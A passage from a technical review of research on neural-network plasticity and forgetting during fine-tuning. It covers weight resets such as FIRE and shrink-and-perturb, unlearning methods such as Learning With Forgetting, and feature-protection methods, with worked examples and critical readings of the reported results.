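Shrink-and-perturb needs a good value of λ. If it is too high, the weights stay hard to train, and if it is too low, the network loses useful knowledge. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, replace this choice with an optimisation problem. For each weight matrix W, they look for the matrix V that is closest to W among those that meet a condition for easy learning:

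minimise the sum of squared differences between V and W, subject to VᵀV = I

Here Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix. The condition means that the columns of V have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so V does not stretch or squash its input along those directions. The solution is a known result from 1966:

V = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

For example, suppose W stretches one input direction by 3 and another by 0.1. Then WᵀW has the values 9 and 0.01 in those directions, and raising them to the power −1/2 gives 1/3 and 10. Multiplying by W gives 3 × 1/3 = 1 and 0.1 × 10 = 1. The result keeps the directions W had learned but not how strongly W stretched each one.

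Computing this exactly is slow for large matrices, so FIRE scales W down and repeats an update that changes each stretch factor s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. A factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Five repetitions were enough in the experiments, and the whole method added less than 1% to training time. Han, Park and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that keeping the weights close to the condition limits the sharpness of the loss, keeps units from becoming inactive and keeps the feature rank high. Dohare and colleagues observed inactive units and falling feature rank, and Rofin and colleagues connect sharpness with overtraining.

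In the vision tests, networks trained first on 10% of the images and then on all of them. FIRE beat every other method with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and with a different network on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 with a small transformer, DASH, which uses the data to decide how much to shrink each weight, beat FIRE, and shrink-and-perturb roughly matched FIRE. FIRE also avoided the sharp drop in accuracy that followed a full reset. None of these runs used data augmentation, so the results of Zaidi and colleagues suggest that part of the gain could disappear in a stronger training setup. Continual backpropagation did poorly here, though it had done better over long sequences of tasks.

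For language, the researchers pre-trained a model with about 100 million weights on Wikipedia text, then trained it on a mixture of that text and other web text. They started the second stage from three checkpoints: the best one and those after 30,000 and 60,000 updates. Without intervention, longer pre-training led to a higher final loss. FIRE gave a lower loss than either ordinary training or tuned shrink-and-perturb, and its loss stayed low even from the longest-trained checkpoint. A full reset did worse than ordinary training, so the prior knowledge it erased was more useful than the plasticity it restored.

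The control experiments applied one reset halfway through training. FIRE beat shrink-and-perturb on all three Atari games. It beat a full reset on one of them and roughly matched it on the other two. On three tasks with a simulated humanoid, FIRE and shrink-and-perturb performed about equally well.

Han, Park and colleagues also measured how far each reset method moved the weights. FIRE stayed closer to the old weights than the other methods and also came closest to the condition for easy learning. It changed the weights less and learned better, which is strong evidence that the benefit comes from repairing the weights and that the loss of knowledge is a side effect to keep small.

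### Resetting a model without its earlier data

Most of these methods let a network relearn what it loses, because the earlier data is still available. Warm-started networks still train on the first half of their images, agents keep their replay buffers, and the language experiment with FIRE keeps Wikipedia text in the training mixture. Han, Park and colleagues name access to past data as the main limitation of their work. Someone who fine-tunes a released model usually has only the target data, which may be a few thousand examples, and a reset may remove knowledge that those examples cannot restore.

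Two experiments are partial exceptions. Dohare and colleagues trained a network on a series of two-class ImageNet tasks, using only the current pair of classes each time. Classes returned in later pairs, but the score counted only the latest task, so it did not measure what the network had forgotten. In the transfer experiment by Ash and Adams, the network had no access to the source dataset after pre-training, and shrink-and-perturb still did at least as well as the better baseline. However, they scored only the target task and used no data augmentation. A developer could also have the model generate text before a reset and train on it afterwards, using the kind of replay that Marek and colleagues tested, but none of these studies combined replay of generated text with a reset.

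*Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* fine-tunes ImageNet models without ImageNet data, as most developers do. The method resets the 5%, 10% or 25% of weights closest to zero once, before fine-tuning starts, on the idea that these weights receive very small gradients and contribute little. The study compares four replacements: the average of the pre-trained weights, that average plus slight noise, and random values from two wider distributions. The table gives test accuracy for ordinary fine-tuning, then for the best variant.

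| Accuracy (%), ordinary → best reset | Textures | Brain scans | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet (0.5 million weights) | 57.9 → 60.4 | 96.1 → 95.3 | 82.3 → 82.7 |
| ResNet-50 (26 million) | 71.7 → 72.0 | 95.1 → 95.6 | 88.8 → 89.7 |
| ViT-B16 (87 million) | 71.6 → 71.8 | 97.7 → 98.0 | 89.9 → 90.7 |

Only one gain exceeds one point. Several others are small enough to be due to chance, because each is the best of many variants. If accuracy varies by about 0.9 points from run to run, an average over ten runs varies by about 0.28. The best of six variants with no real effect would then beat the baseline by about 0.36 points on average. The gains on fruit with the two larger models are more convincing, at 0.8 and 0.9 points with less variation between runs. ResNet-50 also needed far fewer passes through the texture data, 129 instead of 218. The researchers used default settings throughout,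 so tuning the baseline's learning rate or weight decay might have achieved as much.

The mild replacements barely disturb the network, since they move weights near zero to an average that is also close to zero. With no ImageNet images to relearn from, the models gained a little accuracy from these very small changes, but both kinds of wider random replacement consistently lowered it. The study did not test how well the models still recognised ImageNet classes after fine-tuning.

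## Experiments that remove chosen knowledge during fine-tuning

A more direct test than resetting weights is to remove or weaken the pre-trained knowledge that seems to interfere, then compare the result with ordinary fine-tuning and with removing unrelated knowledge.

### Shrinking the weakest features

In *Catastrophic Forgetting Meets Negative Transfer*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) first tested L2-SP, a penalty meant to prevent forgetting by pulling the weights toward their pre-trained values. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, pre-trained on ImageNet, to recognise 67 kinds of indoor scene, with either L2-SP or ordinary weight decay. L2-SP gave more errors, especially when training images were scarce, so holding on to everything from pre-training did some harm.

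To find the harmful part, the researchers used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions and gives each one a strength, called its singular value. Fine-tuning left almost all the directions in the early layers' weights unchanged, but in the late layers it preserved only the strongest ones. The researchers then decomposed the features that the network computes for a batch of images, and found that the smallest singular values were much smaller in networks fine-tuned on more images. They inferred that the weakest directions carry knowledge that does not transfer, and that fine-tuning suppresses it on its own when there is enough data.

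Their method, Batch Spectral Shrinkage, does this suppression deliberately by adding a penalty to the loss:

penalty = η × (sum of the squares of the k smallest singular values of the batch's features)

In the main experiments, η was 0.001, k was 1 and each batch had 48 images. If the smallest singular value is 4, the penalty adds 0.016 to the loss. The method needs no pre-training data. The table shows test accuracy with weight decay alone, then with the penalty added, for different shares of the training images.

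| Accuracy (%) | 15% of images | 30% of images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 45.3 → 47.7 | 59.7 → 63.4 | 78.0 → 78.9 |
| Cars | 36.8 → 40.6 | 60.6 → 64.1 | 87.2 → 87.6 |
| Aircraft | 39.6 → 40.4 | 57.5 → 59.2 | 81.1 → 81.5 |
| Pets | 86.6 → 87.6 | 90.0 → 90.5 | 92.8 → 93.3 |
| Dogs | 81.1 → 81.9 | 84.5 → 84.8 | 86.9 → 87.2 |

Each figure is an average of five runs that mostly varied by 0.1 to 0.3 points, so the larger gains are reliable. These gains shrink as the data grow, as the linear models would predict.

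The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gains. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Catastrophic Forgetting Meets Negative Transfer* (2019) called the experiments "very solid" but did not accept the explanation. Nobody showed what the weak directions encode. The penalty might stop the network from using faint features to memorize a small training set, which is ordinary regularization. Chen and colleagues also tested deleting the weakest directions outright. Deleting more of them (up to eight) helped when there were few images but could lower accuracy when there were enough, so those directions also hold something useful. Deng and colleagues likewise attribute a small advantage after full fine-tuning to weaker features.

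Other work also gives no sign that conflict between tasks lies mainly in the small singular values. *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) analyses weights instead of features and locates both learning and interference in the singular values that fall outside the range expected of a random matrix. That study concerns how new learning damages old tasks, so it does not directly contradict Chen and colleagues.

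Old abilities declined only slightly in the one experiment that tested for this. Chen and colleagues trained a network on two versions of a digit-recognition task, one after the other, using elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the weights that an old task depends on. Adding their own penalty to EWC raised accuracy on the second version from 97.42% to 98.04% and lowered it on the first from 96.60% to 96.46%.

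### Loosening the protection of old weights

EWC can also hold back a new task, and this is the problem that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *AFEC*, set out to fix. EWC trains on

loss on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ F_old × (weight − old weight)²

where F_old is the Fisher information, an estimate of how much the old task's predictions depend on each weight. If the two tasks need different values for the same important weight, the penalty favours the old one.

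AFEC first trains a temporary second set of weights on the new task alone. It then trains the main network with a further penalty, (λₑ/2) × Σ F_new × (weight − temporary weight)², which pulls each weight toward its temporary value. Suppose a weight was 2 after the old task and is 0 in the temporary set, and that λ and λₑ are equal. If the weight's importance is 1 for the old task (F_old) and 3 for the new task (F_new), the two penalties balance at (1 × 2 + 3 × 0)/4 = 0.5. If the importances are swapped, they balance at 1.5. The balance point is closer to the value from the task for which the weight is more important. The derivation starts from a forgetting factor β, which ranges from 0 (keeping everything learned from the old task) to 1 (discarding it all), and λₑ grows with β.

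Wang and colleagues trained a small network on 20 groups of related CIFAR-100 classes, one group after another. After the last group, average accuracy across all groups was 55.2% with AFEC, 51.7% with EWC and 28.4% with no protection. They also measured negative transfer on eight Atari games played in sequence. An unprotected network that continued from earlier games scored on average 31% to 54% lower on each new game than a network started from random weights. AFEC raised the best score on each new game by 28% to 51% compared with EWC, but this does not establish that it matched a network started from random weights.

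In the CIFAR-100 experiments, AFEC lost about as much ability on the old tasks as EWC did, but it learned the new ones better. The improvement therefore did not depend on losing more old ability, despite the name "active forgetting". EWC also protects old weights too strongly, so the comparison shows that too much stability hurts, but ordinary fine-tuning of a language model applies no such protection.

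### How Learning With Forgetting works

Jiang and colleagues study ordinary fine-tuning of language models. They presented their method, Learning With Forgetting (LWF), at the EMNLP conference in November 2025. The abbreviation can be confusing because surveys such as *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) use it for Learning Without Forgetting, an older method with the opposite aim of keeping a model's old outputs the same.

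The method needs a target task and at least one other task to forget, and it has three steps:

1. The base model answers the questions of the task to forget, with three worked examples in the prompt. Its answers stand in for the pre-training data.
2. Each answer receives a score for how strongly it seems to conflict with the target task.
3. During fine-tuning, the model unlearns one high-scoring answer for every seven target examples it learns.

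With 7,000 target examples, for instance, the model would unlearn the 1,000 highest-scoring answers. Each group of eight has the loss

sum of the losses on the seven target examples − β × loss on the answer

Because of the minus sign, training raises the loss on the answer, so the model becomes less likely to produce it. The weight β was 0.05 or 0.1, depending on the task being forgotten.

Computing the score takes a preliminary fine-tuning run on the target task, which gives the weights that the target task prefers and the Fisher information F for each of them. For an answer x, the score is

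½ × Σ F × (base weight − α × gradient of the loss on x − target-task weight)²

with α = 0.01. The expression in brackets starts from the base model, takes one small step that would make the model more likely to give answer x, and measures how far that leaves each weight from the value that the target task prefers. The Fisher information makes distance count more for important weights.

In an invented case with two weights, the base weights are (1, 1), the best weights for the target task are (1.2, 0.9), and the Fisher information is 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second. With no step, the formula gives ½ × (10 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.1²) = 0.205.

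| Answer | Gradient of its loss | Weights after one step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 5) | (0.90, 0.95) | ½ × (10 × 0.3² + 0.05²) = 0.451 |
| B | (−10, 5) | (1.10, 0.95) | ½ × (10 × 0.1² + 0.05²) = 0.051 |
| C | (0, −10) | (1.00, 1.10) | ½ × (10 × 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.220 |

Learning answer A would move the important first weight away from the value that suits the target task, so A gets the highest score and is the one to unlearn. Learning B would move that weight in the right direction. Learning C would also move a weight in the wrong direction, but that weight is unimportant, so C's score is barely above 0.205.

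Unlearning A with a step of the same size moves the weights in the opposite direction, from (1, 1) to (1.10, 1.05), and reduces the weighted distance to the target weights from 0.205 to 0.061. Unlearning a high-scoring answer therefore moves the important weights in much the same direction as training on the target task. High scores may identify knowledge that conflicts with the target task, but they also identify examples whose unlearning amounts to extra training on that task, and the formula does not separate the two.

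Taking one step instead of several barely changes which answers the method selects. When Jiang and colleagues used two, three or four steps, at least 99.8% of the selected answers were the same as with one step.

### Results on question answering

The target tasks were school mathematics, elementary science, sentiment classification, dentistry and psychology. In the main results for each target task, the model unlearned high-scoring answers from a mixed pool of the other four. The paper gives results for the 8-billion-weight model as percentage changes, which the table converts to accuracies.

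| Accuracy (%), ordinary fine-tuning → Learning With Forgetting | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Llama 3, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.7 → 21.1 | 56.6 → 59.1 |
| Science | 43.0 → 45.4 | 68.4 → 73.8 |
| Sentiment | 49.6 → 50.6 | 55.5 → 56.1 |
| Dentistry | 36.9 → 37.4 | 49.4 → 49.8 |
| Psychology | 46.4 → 50.1 | 80.0 → 81.3 |
| Average | 39.1 → 40.9 | 62.0 → 64.0 |

The smaller model's average rose from 39.12% to 40.91%, a gain of 1.8 percentage points, while the larger model, with 8 billion weights, gained 2.0 points on average. Jiang and colleagues note that the relative improvement was mostly smaller for the larger model, which they attribute partly to its stronger baseline. If limited capacity were the cause, the larger model should have gained much less in percentage points too, so these results do not support the capacity explanation.

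A third model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, gained only about half a point on average. Its accuracy in dentistry rose by less than a tenth of a point.

When it unlearned a single other task instead of the mixture, the 1-billion-weight model improved in 18 of the 20 combinations. The two exceptions were in dentistry, where accuracy fell by a relative 4.5% when the model unlearned science and 4.1% when it unlearned psychology. The larger model also did worse with these two combinations, though only slightly with psychology. Jiang and colleagues think the answers in these cases had low scores, so there was little worth unlearning. The largest gain, 10.4%, came from unlearning dentistry while learning school mathematics, though it's hard to see how knowledge of dentistry would interfere with mathematics.

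Jiang and colleagues also adapted three earlier methods to the 1-billion-weight model. All three averaged below the 39.12% of ordinary fine-tuning. Batch Spectral Shrinkage reached 38.94%, a related method that restricts the structure of the weights reached 37.96%, and the forgetting-before-learning method of Ni and colleagues reached 38.37%. However, forgetting before learning was the best of all the methods on science and sentiment. Jiang and colleagues attribute the low averages to two of the methods coming from work on models that do not generate text, and to the third assuming that someone already knows which knowledge is wrong.

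The timing of the unlearning mattered a great deal. When the model unlearned the whole mixed pool before fine-tuning, its science accuracy fell from 43.0% to about 11%, a relative drop of 73.9%. Guessing would score 12.5%, since the questions have eight options. Unlearning only mathematics beforehand caused a relative drop of 65.6%. Gradient ascent had evidently destroyed abilities that fine-tuning failed to rebuild in one pass through the data.

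### Conflict, regularization or extra training?

The main text and appendices report no repeated runs, random seeds or error bars. On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 45% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, although testing both models on the same questions makes the comparison more precise. Three of the five gains on the 1-billion-weight model are smaller than 1.6 points. But the mixed setting beat ordinary fine-tuning in all 15 comparisons across the three models, which would be very unlikely if the method did nothing. The main risk is that the researchers chose β or other settings by looking at the test scores.

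If the gain is real, it could have at least three causes. Unlearning could remove knowledge that misleads the model, the explanation Jiang and colleagues favour. It could act as a regularizer. Or, as the two-weight example suggests, it could add training in the direction that the target task already moves the weights. Extra training could matter because the models were trained for only one pass through the data, at a learning rate of 0.00001. A longer run or a higher rate might have given ordinary fine-tuning the same improvement, but the paper reports neither.

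The closest thing to a control is an experiment that unlearned the lowest-scoring answers instead of the highest-scoring ones. Jiang and colleagues pooled the results over all combinations of tasks and four values of β. Unlearning high-scoring answers gave a better average gain and more consistent results, while unlearning low-scoring answers sometimes caused severe losses. The paper shows the two distributions but not the averages.

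This is good evidence that the choice of answers matters, and so that the benefit isn't just a general effect of unlearning. But it does not isolate conflict as the cause. Unlearning a low-scoring answer, like B in the example, moves the important weights away from values that suit the target task, so the extra-training explanation also predicts harm. Jiang and colleagues also note that unlearning low-scoring answers did not necessarily do harm, which conflict alone does not explain. The pooled results include β values of 0.20 and 0.25, at least twice as strong as in the main experiments, and some of the severe losses may come from those. Unlearning randomly chosen answers, or using the same computation for more target training, would have been a more informative control.

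Another ablation kept the proportion of unlearning steps the same but placed them at random instead of after every seventh example. With the mixed pool, accuracy fell by a relative 0.5% to 10.1% on four of the five tasks and rose by 9.5% on psychology. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that unlearning helps by removing conflicting knowledge, because the spacing should then make little difference. Either regular spacing matters because each unlearning step needs learning steps close by to balance it, or results vary a lot from run to run. Repeated runs would show which explanation is right.

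Jiang and colleagues also measured how much the models forgot. In about half of the combinations, accuracy on the unlearned task dropped by nearly 100%. It dropped far less in others, particularly in many that involved dentistry or psychology. They did not compare the drop with the gain on the target task, which would be the simplest way to test whether the gain depends on the forgetting.

### Side effects on format and on other tasks

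Part of what the models lost was the format of their answers. The mathematics questions require a number, while the other four tasks are multiple choice. Jiang and colleagues asked a model that had learned mathematics and unlearned science to classify the sentiment of a sentence. It reasoned sensibly and concluded that the attitude was negative, but ended with arithmetic instead of an option's letter. The scoring counts any answer in the wrong format as incorrect, so accuracy can collapse because a model has stopped choosing letters, even if it still knows the subject. Jiang and colleagues call this superficial forgetting and recommend avoiding obvious differences in format between the task to learn and the task to forget.

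Answer format may also help explain why unlearning dentistry improved mathematics. Every unlearned dentistry answer ends with an option letter, so unlearning these answers discourages the model from ending with a letter, a habit that is useless for arithmetic. Format cannot explain the gains on the other four tasks, which are all multiple-choice and mostly improved when the model unlearned one of the others.

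Unlearning also often lowered accuracy on tasks that were neither learned nor deliberately forgotten. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, average accuracy on these tasks fell in nine of 12 combinations of the four multiple-choice tasks and rose in the other three. The largest drop was 17.4%, after learning science and unlearning psychology. The harm was smaller when the target task was dentistry or psychology.

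The method did much less for translation. Across four target languages, BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation, changed by at most half a percent of its value. Jiang and colleagues got erratic results with the mathematics questions in five languages. Learning them in Italian while unlearning Chinese, Spanish or Turkish cut accuracy by 25% to 35%, yet unlearning a mixture of all the other languages raised it by 25%. The mixture included English, the only language that helped Italian when unlearned alone, so the selected answers may have been mostly English. Accuracy in Italian also started at only 6.7%, so a handful of questions could change it by a large percentage.

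### Replacing facts that are known to be out of date

The case for removal should be strongest when the old knowledge directly contradicts the new. Ni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Forgetting before Learning*, studied how to update facts in language models, such as the name of a president. Their method first trains the model further on the old facts and records how the weights change. It then moves the weights the opposite way and fine-tunes on the new facts:

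weights after forgetting = weights − λ × (weights after more training on the old facts − weights)

If more training on the old facts raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.54 and λ is 0.3, the forgetting step sets the weight to 0.488.

Instead of real updates, the datasets use true "old" answers and false "new" ones, which ensures that the model has not already learned the new answers. Before the experiment, Ni and colleagues trained each model on the old answers for three passes through the data so that it had something to forget. The table gives accuracy on the new answers when both stages train all the weights.

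| Accuracy on the new answers (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning | Forgetting first |
|---|---|---|
| ZsRE questions, LLaMA2-7B | 81.0 | 84.7 |
| ZsRE questions, LLaMA-7B | 70.5 | 83.1 |
| ZsRE questions, BLOOM-7B | 44.6 | 44.8 |
| CounterFact, LLaMA2-7B | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| CounterFact, LLaMA-7B | 32.1 | 56.4 |

Forgetting first also improved accuracy on rephrased questions, and it usually left answers to unrelated questions about as stable as ordinary fine-tuning did, or more stable. This is better evidence of interference than the gains from Learning With Forgetting, because the researchers knew exactly which answers conflicted and the gains here are often larger.

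Some of the gain may still come from a weak baseline. In the last row, Ni and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001, a fifth of the rate for LLaMA2-7B, and ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 21.6% to 32.1%. A higher rate might have narrowed the gap without any forgetting. They adjusted λ separately for each combination of model, dataset and training method, from 0.05 to 3, and found that subtracting too much could destroy the model's basic abilities. No run subtracted the effect of training on unrelated facts, the control that would show whether the content of the forgotten answers matters.

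The model could also learn a new answer without first losing the old one. Ni and colleagues show the model's answers to five sample questions at each stage. When asked which family a group of lichens belongs to, the model still gave the old answer after the forgetting step but then learned the new one. On another question, the model also kept the old answer after the forgetting step, but its final answer was neither the old one nor the new one. Perhaps the step makes an old answer easier to replace by weakening it without removing it. Other tests are needed to determine whether unlearned knowledge is really gone.

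Someone who fine-tunes a model for dentistry or mathematics has no such list of wrong answers. That probably explains why the method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning when Jiang and colleagues adapted it to their tasks.

### Unlearning parts of the fine-tuning data

Unlearning can improve fine-tuning without involving pre-trained knowledge. In *Forgetting*, Taheri Ghahrizjani, Wang and colleagues (2025) unlearn individual tokens in the fine-tuning data. They first fine-tune a reference model on a separate sample of data, then score each token by subtracting the reference model's loss from the base model's. A token whose loss falls from 2.0 to 1.2 scores +0.8, and one whose loss rises from 1.0 to 1.3 scores −0.3. The main model then trains normally on the 70% of tokens with the highest scores and unlearns the rest. The weight on unlearning starts at zero and rises steadily to about 0.25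 by the end of training.

Taheri Ghahrizjani and colleagues trained three Llama models on a mixture of instruction datasets and tested them on five benchmarks, including tests of reasoning, truthfulness and school mathematics. The table gives the average score over three runs. The "ignore" method trains on 50% of the tokens, the share that worked best for it, and leaves out the low-scoring rest without unlearning them.

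| Average score (%) | 1 billion weights | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 27.6 | 37.4 | 42.7 |
| Train on all tokens | 30.4 | 46.9 | 51.0 |
| Ignore low-scoring tokens | 32.4 | 48.8 | 55.1 |
| Unlearn low-scoring tokens | 34.9 | 52.2 | 59.3 |

Most of these averages vary by less than half a point between runs, so the differences are not noise. Unlearning also beat ignoring when both used the same 70% of tokens, by 52.2% to 48.4% on the model with 3 billion weights. This comparison separates the effect of unlearning from the effect of not learning, and the work on Learning With Forgetting lacks one like it. But the researchers chose the strength of unlearning by its results on these same benchmarks, so the gains are somewhat overstated.

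It is less clear what the scores identify. Setting the cutoff at zero, so that the model unlearns exactly the tokens that became harder to predict, made performance worse, even though 67% of tokens had positive scores and the best share was 70%. Taheri Ghahrizjani and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that tokens with negative scores are harmful. They describe the unlearning as regularization that keeps the model from overfitting noisy text.

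If unlearning works as a regularizer here, it could do the same in Learning With Forgetting, which also uses gradient ascent alongside ordinary training. In Learning With Forgetting, however, the model unlearns its own answers about other subjects. Still, unlearning can clearly improve performance by a few points when the forgotten text has nothing to do with pre-training.

### Forgetting first or learning first

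If old knowledge takes up room that a new task needs, a model should learn the new task better after forgetting some of it. In *Knowledge Swapping via Learning and Unlearning*, Xing, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested forgetting before learning and learning before forgetting. They made an image classifier pre-trained on 100 ImageNet classes learn five new classes and forget five old ones while keeping the other 95. The forgetting stage raises the loss on the unwanted classes up to a fixed limit and trains on the classes to keep. The table shows averages over four experiments, with new classes of birds, satellite images, pets and diseased plants.

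| Accuracy (%) | New classes | Classes to forget |
|---|---|---|
| Learn only | 96.7 | 82.4 |
| Forget, then learn | 96.4 | 75.9 |
| Learn, then forget | 96.1 | 0.0 |

Forgetting first did not help the model learn the new classes any better than learning alone, and the result was similar with ten classes instead of five. The order made a large difference only to the forgetting. Accuracy on the unwanted classes was 0.4% after the forgetting stage, but it rose to between 71% and 81% once the model learned the new classes, even though the new training data contained no images of the unwanted ones. Xing and colleagues therefore recommend learning first, and their "better" refers to cleaner removal, not a higher score on the new task.

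They attribute the return of the old classes to where in the network forgetting and learning happen. Forgetting mainly altered the later layers, which represent whole objects, while learning mainly altered the early layers, which represent edges and textures. The changes in the early layers then undid the effect of the adjustments in the later layers that had blocked the old classes.

The classifier is a weak test of the capacity argument, because it learned the new classes almost perfectly without forgetting anything first, and nothing suggests that the unwanted classes conflicted with the new ones. Harder tasks gave mixed results. When the model labeled every pixel of an image, forgetting first gave lower scores on the new classes than learning alone on three of four datasets (for example, 54.3 against 59.8 on satellite images) and about the same on the fourth. When it located objects in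 photographs, forgetting five classes first, including "person" and "bed", raised the score on five new dog breeds from 67.5 to 78.5. However, the dog breed score had already risen from 0 to 9.7 during the forgetting stage, so that stage probably trained on those breeds too, and the extra training may explain some of the gain. The same procedure gained only about one point on five new kinds of bird.

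## Experiments that protect pre-trained knowledge

Researchers can also do the reverse and protect old knowledge during fine-tuning. If the model then scores higher on the target task than it does after ordinary fine-tuning, forgetting was hurting its performance on that task. If protection only preserves older abilities, forgetting was an avoidable side effect.

### Skills that an agent needs later

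A classifier is usually fine-tuned on shuffled examples, so it practises every part of the target task from the start. A reinforcement-learning agent collects its own data and sees only the opening of its task until it is good enough to get further. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) shows that agents can lose their pre-trained skills for the later parts in the meantime.

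In their simplest example, an agent walks right from its home to fetch an apple, then walks left to bring it back. It earns 1 for each step in the correct direction and loses 1 for each wrong step. It sees a single number, −c on the way out and c on the way back. The probability that it steps right is the logistic function of (w × number + b), so it has only two weights to learn, w and b. Pre-training covers only the way back.

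The table uses invented weights with c = 0.2. Training on the way back from zero moves b five times as far as w, because w is multiplied by only 0.2. Learning the way out then moves b up by 8 and w down by 1.6, the same five-to-one ratio.

| | w | b | Steps right on the way out | Steps left on the way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pre-training on the way back | −1 | −5 | 0.8% | 99.5% |
| After learning the way out | −2.6 | 3 | 97% | 8% |

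The agent relies mostly on b, which has the same effect in both parts, so learning to go right on the way out makes it go right on the way back too. With c = 2, pre-training would give about w = −2 and b = −1. The agent would already step right 95% of the time on the way out, so it would have almost nothing to unlearn. In the experiments, forgetting was indeed worse for small c. It was also worse when the apple was further away, because the agent took longer to reach it and so went longer without practising the return.

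Wołczyk and colleagues tested four ways to retain the old skills in larger tasks:

- EWC protects the weights that mattered most to the old agent.
- Behavioural cloning uses situations saved from pre-training, along with the old agent's action probabilities in them. An extra loss penalises the agent for departing from those probabilities.
- Kickstarting applies the same penalty in the situations that the agent meets during fine-tuning.
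- Episodic memory keeps pre-training experience in the replay buffer.

One task required a simulated robot arm to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a bolt out of a wall and push an object around a wall, all in one attempt. The pre-trained agent could do only the last two stages. During ordinary fine-tuning, it forgot them while it learned the first two, then relearned them slowly. It did no better than an agent trained from scratch. With behavioural cloning, the agent completed all four stages in 80% of attempts. Episodic memory also helped, and EWC helped less.

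In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with rooms full of traps, the researchers pre-trained an agent on Room 7 and the rooms after it, then fine-tuned it on the whole game. Under ordinary fine-tuning, its success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached the room again, but never returned to its old level. With behavioural cloning, the success rate stayed close to its old level, and the agent learned the whole game faster and scored higher than with ordinary fine-tuning or training from scratch. EWC also preserved the skill in Room 7, but the agent's overall score levelled off lower, so retaining the skill did not guarantee a good result.

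The third test used NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels for every run. The agent had first learned from 115 billion recorded moves by AutoAscend, a hand-written program that was then the best automated player. Before fine-tuning, the agent scored just over 5,000 points, a record for a neural network, but it rarely left the first level because small errors in its imitation added up. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its score, which did not recover. With kickstarting, it passed 10,000 points. Behavioural cloning also beat the old record, while EWC did poorly.

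To see what the agents had lost, Wołczyk and colleagues placed them directly in deeper parts of the dungeon, including Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that brings no immediate reward but unlocks valuable equipment. Ordinary fine-tuning destroyed the agent's ability to solve Sokoban, since other behaviour brought more reward in the short term. Kickstarting also struggled to preserve this ability, because the agent reached no Sokoban levels early in fine-tuning and so could not practise on them.

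Protection raised the target score in all three tasks, and that score was the only measure the researchers used to judge the agents. But the old skills were part of the target task. In the robot and Montezuma experiments, the researchers arranged this by pre-training the agents on the later stages, and in NetHack the agent had pre-trained on the same game. The results therefore do not show that unrelated knowledge is worth keeping. They are also compatible with the benefits of resets that Nikishin and colleagues found, because those agents had overfitted their first experiences and could relearn what they lost from a full replay buffer.

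### A new output layer can distort good features

A version of the problem also occurs in supervised fine-tuning. Much of the later work on protecting features takes this version from *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022). A classifier with new classes needs a new output layer, which usually starts with random weights. Kumar and colleagues compared training only this layer, with the rest of the network frozen, against fine-tuning the whole network. They measured accuracy on new examples from the same source as the fine-tuning data and from a different source. For instance, a network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 photographs might get 98% right on CIFAR-10 but only 82% on STL, another collection of photographs. The table gives averages over ten such pairs of datasets, for networks with good pre-trained features.

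| Accuracy (%) | Same source | Different source |
|---|---|---|
| Train the output layer only | 83 | 66 |
| Fine-tune everything | 85 | 59 |
| Train the output layer first, then everything | 86 | 69 |

A small calculation in the style of their theory explains the second row. Suppose a network computes one feature from two inputs, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and multiplies it by an output weight v. Pre-training has found the right feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the correct answer on the target task is 2x₁ + 2x₂, so only v needs to change, to 2. But x₂ is zero in every fine-tuning example.

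If the output weight v starts at zero and all the weights train in very small steps, training stops at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60, whose product is 2. The weight b₂ never receives a gradient, so it stays at 1. The network fits every training example, but it multiplies x₂ by 1.25 instead of 2, so its predictions are wrong whenever x₂ is not zero. If v trains first with the features frozen, it reaches 2 and the error is zero, so further training does not change the features.

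Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion, because fine-tuning changes the features in the directions that the data cover and leaves the others unchanged. They prove that stopping early does not help when the features are good and the data cover only some directions. Measurements in real networks agreed with the theory. Fine-tuning moved the features of images from the same source as the training data more than those of images from different sources, and training the output layer first reduced both changes by a factor of 10 to 100.

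In the theory of Tahir and colleagues, the fine-tuning data also leaves some directions uncovered, but the pre-trained knowledge left in them is wrong, and fine-tuning fails to erase it. Here that knowledge is right, and fine-tuning makes it inconsistent with the rest of the network.

Protecting pre-trained knowledge improved results by only one point on data from the same source as the training data, but by ten points on data from a different source. An X-ray classifier meant for many hospitals could therefore benefit much more than one used only at the hospital that supplied its training data.

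Later work has adopted the two-step method and qualified the explanation. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (2023) argues that distortion does not fully explain how the different methods behave. It adds a second factor, simplicity bias, which is the tendency of networks to rely on the simplest features that fit the training data.

### Protecting features instead of weights

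Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, tested whether training the output layer first also protects unrelated abilities. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model pre-trained on 400 million captioned images, on ten image-classification tasks, from car models to satellite photographs. To measure forgetting, they froze the fine-tuned network, trained a new output layer for each of the other tasks, and compared its accuracy with that of the original network tested the same way.

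They also proposed a penalty called LDIFS:

loss = loss on the target task + λ × (average squared distance between the network's features now and before fine-tuning)

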